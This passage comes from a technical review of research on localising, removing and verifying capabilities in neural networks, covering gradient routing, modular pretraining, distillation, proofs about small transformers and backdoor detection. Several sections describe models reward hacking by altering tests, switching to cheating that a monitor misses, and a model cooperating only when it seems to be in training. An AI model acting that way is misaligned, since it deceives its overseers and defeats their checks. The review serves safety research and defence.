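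Nearness can explain why a model relearns quickly, but not why it recovers facts that are missing from the retraining data. A model close to weights that give the right birthdays is presumably also close to weights that give wrong ones, and training on other people's birthdays doesn't favor the right ones. The unlearned weights must therefore still contain information that distinguishes right birthdays from wrong ones. The table shows what each explanation predicts for independent facts, assuming that any suppression happens in the later layers.

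| Experiment | Dormant copy elsewhere | Suppression | Nearness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on half the facts, test the other half | Other half returns | Other half returns | Other half stays lost |
| Reset the weights known to store the facts, then retrain on half | Other half returns | Other half stays lost | Other half stays lost |
| Restore the original later layers, without retraining | Facts stay lost, unless the copy is in those layers | Facts return | Facts stay lost |

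Deeb and Roger's results on pre-training knowledge rule out nearness alone as the explanation for the recovery, but they don't distinguish a dormant copy from suppression. Researchers could do that by running the second experiment on models like those of Boglioni and colleagues, where they know which weights to reset. On present evidence, suppression more likely explains most of the recovery.

The same claim is harder to make about harmful behaviour. Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't work for a capability such as programming, because learning part of a skill helps with the rest. The pruned models that wrote harmful answers again after fine-tuning on 30 examples may have kept most of the ability or quickly learned a general habit from those examples. Relearning tests can show that such a model is unsafe to release, but not where the ability was located.

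## Training a network so that a capability has a known place

A capability is hard to find in a finished network partly because training could have put it in many different places. A developer who controls training can choose the place in advance. For example, the network (a + b)x computes 6x whenever a + b = 6. A developer who may want to delete this function later would choose a = 6 and b = 0, which puts the whole function in a. Boglioni and colleagues built their test models this way, so that training on each group of personal details changed only the weights assigned to that group.

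Ordinary training sometimes concentrates a function in one part of a network, but nobody chooses which part. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a small attention model with three heads and three features. The heads could share each feature in many ways without changing the predictions, but gradient descent from small random weights puts almost all of each feature in one head. The random starting values determine which one. Each head's contribution is a product of several weights, so a head that starts slightly ahead also learns faster. In a model like (a + b)x, where each contribution uses only one weight, a and b grow equally.

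### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) describe a training method that lets the developer decide which weights learn from which data. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained to write children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's ability to write about forests, so they labelled every story containing words such as "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total.

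The researchers added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the labelled stories, they reduced or reversed the learning of the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons did most of the learning. All the neurons still took part in every prediction. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

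When every forest story was labelled, leaving those stories out of the training data was the removal method that best withstood retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than leaving out the labelled stories did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

### Absorption

Gradient routing can work when some labels are missing because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the network (a + b)x starts with a = 0 and b = 0 and should learn 6x. Labelled examples change only a, while unlabelled ones change a and b equally. If half the examples are labelled, a grows twice as fast as b, and training ends with a = 4 and b = 2.

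| Examples with labels | Setting after training | Function after deleting a | Function if labelled examples are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | (5.45, 0.55) | 0.55x | 6x |
| 50% | (4, 2) | 2x | 6x |

The last column assumes that the remaining examples are enough to learn the whole function, so filtering fails completely if it misses any. With routing, a learns most of the function from the labelled examples, which leaves less error for b to correct. Cloud and colleagues propose that in larger networks, labelled examples also create features in the chosen region, and that related unlabelled examples then use and strengthen those features.

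"Gradient Routing" describes a model with 303 million parameters in which learning from the word "California" was confined to one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though learning from those words had not been confined to it.

They also routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. Virology loss rose more than general loss only after 32 steps of repair on general text and a short retraining on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words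 from the loss calculation hardly changed the virology figure.

### Masking gradients during pre-training

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. Labelled examples of the unwanted subject change only the weights in a chosen region of each layer. For some examples that are clearly about other subjects, the method switches these regions off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining examples train the whole network normally.

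They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that learned from English and Spanish stories. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. They deliberately left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved region, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

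These labelling errors were random, so they probably do less harm than real ones would. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of dangerous text, leaving the region with no labelled examples of it. Inconsistent labels can also weaken isolation. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines memorised passages to chosen neurons, but does so less well when half of a passage's repetitions carry the wrong identifier.

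For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared masking with leaving out only the biology articles, and with leaving out the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well. The table gives the loss of ability as a share of training computation, so 5% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same level with 5% less computation.

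| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leave out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leave out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures occur because the computation saved by filtering was used to train the filtered models on more general articles. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the stricter filter did, but it modestly reduced general ability.

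The masked model also resisted relearning when the researchers retrained it on biology. It needed 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's level, compared with 325 and 350 for the two filtered models and only 50 for a model that had unlearned biology with RMU. Part of the masked model's resistance came from being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained filtered model of equal general ability, its later relearning matched that of the model trained without biology articles. Masking was therefore about as hard to reverse as leaving out the biology articles.

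A developer might also want to keep the full model for trusted biologists. With the strictest masking, even the full model performed at biology as if it had been trained with 85% less computation. Looser masking reduced this loss to 30%, and deleting the region still raised it to 88%.

### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. One training run then yields a version of the model for every combination of subjects.

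In models with 800 million parameters, removing a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data (data filtering), even after a short attempt to retrain the model on that subject. The results stayed close to those of data filtering up to 5 billion parameters, and the removed abilities fell further behind as the models grew. But the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they measured loss rather than the ability to do dangerous tasks.

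A simpler method worked equally well when every text had a label. The researchers trained a model on general text, froze it and trained a separate LoRA update for each subject. Each capability has a known place because only its update was trained on the relevant data. Unlike the modules, these updates worked less well when several were combined.

The modules also had a clear advantage when only half of the data had labels. After removal, the modular model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. Some of the remaining ability is general skill with language, which also helps to predict the text of a virology paper.

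### Moving knowledge into new experts

Mixture-of-experts models already consist of many subnetworks, but their experts don't neatly match subjects. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), an ablation study of a model with 218 billion parameters, reports that the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that keeping only a quarter of the experts, chosen for each subject, lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

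Researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters to be more modular by making all the words in a document choose from the same pool of experts. The model scored only about 1 point lower when it kept just a quarter of its experts. The experts chosen for a subject, together with the model's shared parts, are therefore nearly sufficient for that subject. This doesn't show that deleting them would remove the model's ability in the subject, because other experts might be sufficient too.

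In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge in already trained models of 26 to 35 billion parameters into experts that could be deleted. In each layer, they copied the eight experts used most for hazardous texts relative to general texts. They trained the copies on hazardous texts and the original experts on general ones, then deleted the copies. Finally, they used RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remained. The table tracks the scores of one model, Intern-S2, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

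| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% |
| After training the new experts | 79.4% |
| Same, with as many random original experts removed | 78.9% |
| Same, with the new experts removed | 64.3% |
| New experts removed, rest cleaned with RMU | 29.6% |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 61.9% |

Removing the new experts lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones, so the knowledge had partly moved into them. But most of it also remained in the rest of the model, and RMU caused the larger part of the final drop. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model restored more than half of the lost accuracy, which shows that they held much of the knowledge.

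The removal survived ordinary fine-tuning better than RMU alone did. In another model, Qwen3.5, 250 million tokens of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% after RMU alone. In Intern-S2, accuracy rose more, from 29.6% to 55.0%. Jin and colleagues also ran this fine-tuning with the new experts in place, where they could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned, and then removed them. This is a fair test of a developer's own training before release, but someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, so the same protection might not apply.

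### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs, can remove a capability without locating it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with two 100-million-parameter models, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two nearly matched. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

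All three networks computed nearly the same function on the test languages, but the one earlier trained on two languages kept something in its weights that did not show in its outputs. This is the clearest demonstration that a network's safety can depend on which of many nearly equivalent parameter settings it has.

Developers won't usually have a model that never learned the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first, then distilled the result into a fresh network. To save computation, they also tried damaging the unlearned weights instead of replacing them:

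new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to erase, and β scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. Larger values of α slowed relearning but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

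The method worked less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. Relearning slowed, but the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as pre-training did. The result also depends on how well the first unlearning step works, because the new network can learn whatever the old one still shows in its outputs.

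### Knowledge that a model can rebuild

Neither deletion nor filtering prevents a model from working out dangerous information from what it still knows. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is ordinary biology. A developer can try to confine a narrower part of that knowledge, but removing one ability may unavoidably weaken another that depends on it. Jin and colleagues saw this overlap when they removed hazardous biology. Biology and health made up 15% of the questions on MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75% of the fall in the score.

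A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering, and recommend using it alongside other defences.

### Confining a disposition

Text about viruses is fairly easy to label, but text that shows a disposition is harder because it can be about any subject. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to confine reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating. They added two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one of them removable. When a monitor detected cheating, only the removable set learned from the attempt, and otherwise both sets learned.

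In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, where it could cheat by altering the test that checked its answer. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model switched to another method and cheated on about 26% of puzzles. With gradient routing, the full model cheated on up to 38%, but after they deleted the removable neurons the rate was 1.6%, below the 4.7% before this training. The share of puzzles the model solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When they deleted the same neurons from a model trained without gradient routing, it still cheated on about 22% of puzzles.

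This is good evidence that a developer can confine a disposition learned during a particular training run. It is weaker evidence of absorption, because the model already earned full marks by detectable cheating, and the undetectable kinds never became common enough to need absorbing. In some smaller tests, models did use undetectable cheating throughout training, and deletion still suppressed it. But Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported as a sign of absorption.

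They also trained Qwen3-32B on records of programming tasks, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating records. After deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 tasks when a prompt told it to cheat. Qwen3-32B before this training cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on honest records. Deletion therefore made the model less likely to cheat, and so less likely to follow that instruction, than if it had never seen the cheating records. Without such a prompt, most of the methods gave similarly low rates of cheating. The researchers trained only one model for each method.

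Honesty would be harder to confine. Whether a sentence is honest depends on whether the model believes it, so a label based on the text alone may be wrong. A monitor that misses skilful deception would also label only the clumsy kind, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the removable neurons fails if what they learn doesn't extend to undetected cases.

Gradient routing is designed for things developers want to delete, but they want to keep honesty. If they confined honesty or refusal to a known set of neurons, anyone with the weights could delete it just as easily. Confining an unwanted disposition and removing it before release is safer, but this requires labelled examples of it during training.

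## Verifying a safety property from the weights

A developer who has deleted an unwanted disposition from a model still needs to know whether the model is safe. A check could certify that the model behaves safely on the tested inputs, that it does so on every input in some class, or that it will still do so after further training. These claims need different evidence, and only the last might require locating the safety property in the weights.

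### What each claim requires

Testing requires no knowledge of the weights. A tester runs the model and records what it does, and every equivalent setting of the weights gives the same record.

A claim about every input in a class includes inputs that nobody has tested, so it needs a proof. Suppose the network (a + b)x refuses whenever its output is above 4. If a + b = 6, it refuses for every x of at least 1. This proof uses only the sum, so it holds when (a, b) is (6, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 6), and it doesn't require deciding which weight is responsible for the refusal. Watanabe's argument against checking parameters therefore doesn't rule out such proofs.

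Networks that compute the same function can behave differently after further training. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by two weights in sequence, p and q, and refuses when the result is above 4. The settings (2, 3) and (0.1, 60) both compute 6x, so both networks refuse when x = 1. If training can move each weight by at most 0.05, the first network will still compute at least 5.75x and refuse at x = 1. The second network's output can fall to about 3x, in which case it will answer at x = 1.

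No guarantee can cover unlimited training, since someone could overwrite every weight. A guarantee has to assume a limit on the training data, on how far the weights move or on which weights can change. Only a limit on which weights can change requires locating the safety property in the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) contrasts its proofs about particular trained models with older work that gives statistical guarantees about a known training procedure. Those older guarantees don't apply if someone downloads a model and trains it with a different procedure.

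| Claim | Do all equivalent settings share it? | Does it need a location? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on tested inputs | Yes | No |
| Safe on every input in a class | Yes | No, but knowing the mechanism can shorten the proof |
| Safe after later training | Not necessarily | Yes, if the protection consists of freezing part of the model |

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies, each a program that uses a model's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The program's calculations make up most of the proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

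The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

One shortcut replaces sequences that contain many different numbers with simpler ones. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, the researchers prove that the model must answer 50 if it does so for every simpler sequence that contains 50, ends in 30 and includes at most one of the other two numbers. They only need to consider combinations of three numbers, however long the sequence is. Even shorter proofs come from analyzing parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for each.

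| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check parts separately, with a correction for what they share | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check parts separately, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

To measure how much each proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour. The count is about a billion for the longest proof, which treats the model as a black box, and about 16,000 for the proof that checks combinations of three numbers. So a proof needs an explanation of the mechanism only if it has to be short.

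Short proofs matter because running every input soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. For sequences of 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof based on three numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. A safety case would need more, because the proof gives no guarantee for the remaining 11.6% of sequences, and rare dangerous inputs could be among them. The method also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest number but hard for responding to a harmful request.

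### Why small errors loosen the bound

Much of the gap between 99.92% and 34.9% comes from assuming worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to a score on some inputs and subtracts 10 on the rest, while another part always does the opposite. Their total is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for −20. The correction in the table reduces this problem by moving what the two parts have in common into one of them before taking the worst cases.

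Errors without known structure are harder to handle. If a simplified description of a model leaves 100 independent errors of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up to about 1, and at worst to 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof fails because it must allow for the worst case.

Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices whose product determines the attention scores. In that product, one pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

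The worst-case error grows with depth. If each layer can double an incoming error and adds 0.1 of its own, the worst-case error after ten layers is about 102.

### A test of explanations

A failed proof can also expose a gap in an explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They unified two earlier studies' different explanations of how such networks work and turned the unified explanation into a proof. The proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half of them.

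All the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks didn't work as the explanation described. Equivalent networks produce the same outputs, but a short proof written for one mechanism may not work for another.

One of the earlier explanations also gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, although causal interventions had seemed to support it. When the researchers repeated those interventions on a network they knew the explanation didn't fit, the results also seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. A loose bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof might give a tighter bound.

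### How large the models have become

Researchers have since extended proofs to other properties and larger models, but nobody has verified a property such as refusal in a modern language model. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) developed an algorithm that can prove that a model's output after a given text will stay the same whatever anyone adds, up to a set length. This kind of claim is right for safety because it covers every addition within that limit, but they tested the algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

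*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. The method uses a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one list of features, and turns this description into a proof. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

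Researchers often interpret a language model through simpler stand-ins, trained to imitate its layers with a few understandable features. An inspector who reads those features needs to know that the stand-in matches the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed upper limits on the mismatch in each layer of GPT-2 when words are replaced with synonyms. The mismatch was larger in later layers, where they judge it arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Training one stand-in to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive synonym replacement.

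This fragility matters for inspection. In one example, a small change of wording replaced the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen with features about workplace culture. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of single-synonym replacements. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because the verification tools can't yet track a set of inputs through the full model.

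Other work proves facts about mechanisms as well as outputs. For pre-trained transformers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends observations of a mechanism on one input to a limited neighbourhood around that input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with provable guarantees. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), this kind of search can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs and contains nothing unnecessary, but so far only in small models. Such a circuit may not be the only one, since Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in one tiny network.

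Another option is to give up certainty and estimate how errors typically combine. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs, by tracking the averages and correlations of activations from layer to layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, the method estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Ordinary testing with that much computation would probably never produce such an event. The networks had random weights, however, and the researchers expect that applying the method to trained networks will also require information about how training shaped them.

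### When a defender can detect a hidden change

A model might be safe on almost every input and dangerous on a few that somebody chose. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no. An attacker picks a function from a known class. The attacker then receives a random input, the trigger, and replaces the function with another from the same class that answers differently on the trigger but agrees on nearly all other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

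The defender has a full description of the suspect function but no original to compare it with. One strategy is to label random inputs with the suspect function and learn a new function from these examples. If the change affects one input in a million, about 200,000 examples will probably miss it. The new function then tends to give the original answer on the trigger, and its disagreement with the suspect function reveals the change. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

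Whether this works depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules that refuse an input when its score exceeds an adjustable threshold have dimension 1, because no threshold refuses the lower-scoring of two inputs and accepts the higher-scoring one. A defender with unlimited computing time can almost always detect a change if the fraction of inputs it affects is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the dimension is 1,000, a change that affects one input in a million is detectable, but one that affects one in a thousand may not be. Rarer changes are easier to detect because a simple class contains few functions that make an exception for so few inputs.

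Large neural networks can fit any labeling of a very large number of inputs, so this guarantee would cover only extremely rare changes. The strategy can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues point to proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, inspection cannot feasibly reveal some planted changes.

For some classes of functions, the defender can do better by looking at how the function computes its output. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, fewer than one random input in a thousand needs 20 or more tests. A change that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of such a long path, so the defender only has to count the tests an input goes through. This check uses the tree's mechanism but doesn't require a list of safe parts.

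The random trigger is a strong assumption. If the attacker could choose the trigger in advance, the original and altered functions could look equally normal. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. That model's triggers aren't chosen at random, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. They suggest that access to the training process could help the defender.

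### Checks that depend on how the function is written

Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which degeneracy defeats a check on a mechanism. A formula with 21 yes-or-no inputs outputs yes when the last two are both yes. An altered version also outputs yes when the first 20 are all yes. If we write the altered formula plainly, one of its parts switches on for about one random input in a million, so a defender who watches for rare internal events would notice the trigger. But we can write the same function as nested steps, none of which receives a combination of inputs rarer than one in eight, and then the check finds nothing unusual. They suggest rewriting a formula before checking it, much as researchers align two networks before comparing their weights.

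The table sorts checks by whether their results stay the same under a symmetry, such as mixing inside an attention head, and whether they stay the same when another mechanism with the same outputs replaces the original.

| Check | Same result after a symmetry? | Same result with another mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Prove a claim by running every input | Yes | Yes |
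| Remove a whole attention head | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Calculate a bound from the product of the query and key matrices | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Calculate a bound after simplifying those matrices separately | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Read one weight inside an attention head | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

A valid proof stays valid wherever its program can run, but the accuracy it guarantees may change. An inspector who gets a loose bound may therefore be able to tighten it by rewriting the weights without changing the function they compute.

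### An intact safety region

Suppose a model calculates a refusal score of 6h − 10t and refuses above 4, where h is 1 for a harmful request and t is 1 only when the request contains a rare phrase. An inspector finds the weight 6, removes it and sees refusals stop. They put it back and confirm that it hasn't changed since the last safety test. These findings are correct, but the model still answers a harmful request that contains the phrase, because the score is then −4. Removing the weight −10 has no effect on requests without the phrase, so a search that uses only those requests will not find it.

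The inspector has shown that a refusal mechanism is present, but to show that no competing mechanism can override it, they also need a limit on what the rest of the model can do. If everything else can lower the score by at most 1.5 on any input in the class, the score for a harmful request is at least 4.5, and the model refuses. Knowing where the mechanism is makes the proof shorter, but the proof still needs this limit. Gross and colleagues include a similar step in their proofs. After showing that the attention head copies the largest number, they check that the route around the head can't outweigh it.

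An inspector lacks the same limit when clearing a model by deleting a region that produces harmful answers, or by finding that region empty. Either check rules out one known route to harmful answers but leaves the others unexamined. The limit is hard to establish in a larger model. When Braun and colleagues searched for the worst combination of supposedly unimportant pieces in their 67-million-parameter model, its predictions changed drastically. To support a claim about later training, the limit would have to hold for all the nearby functions that the training could reach.
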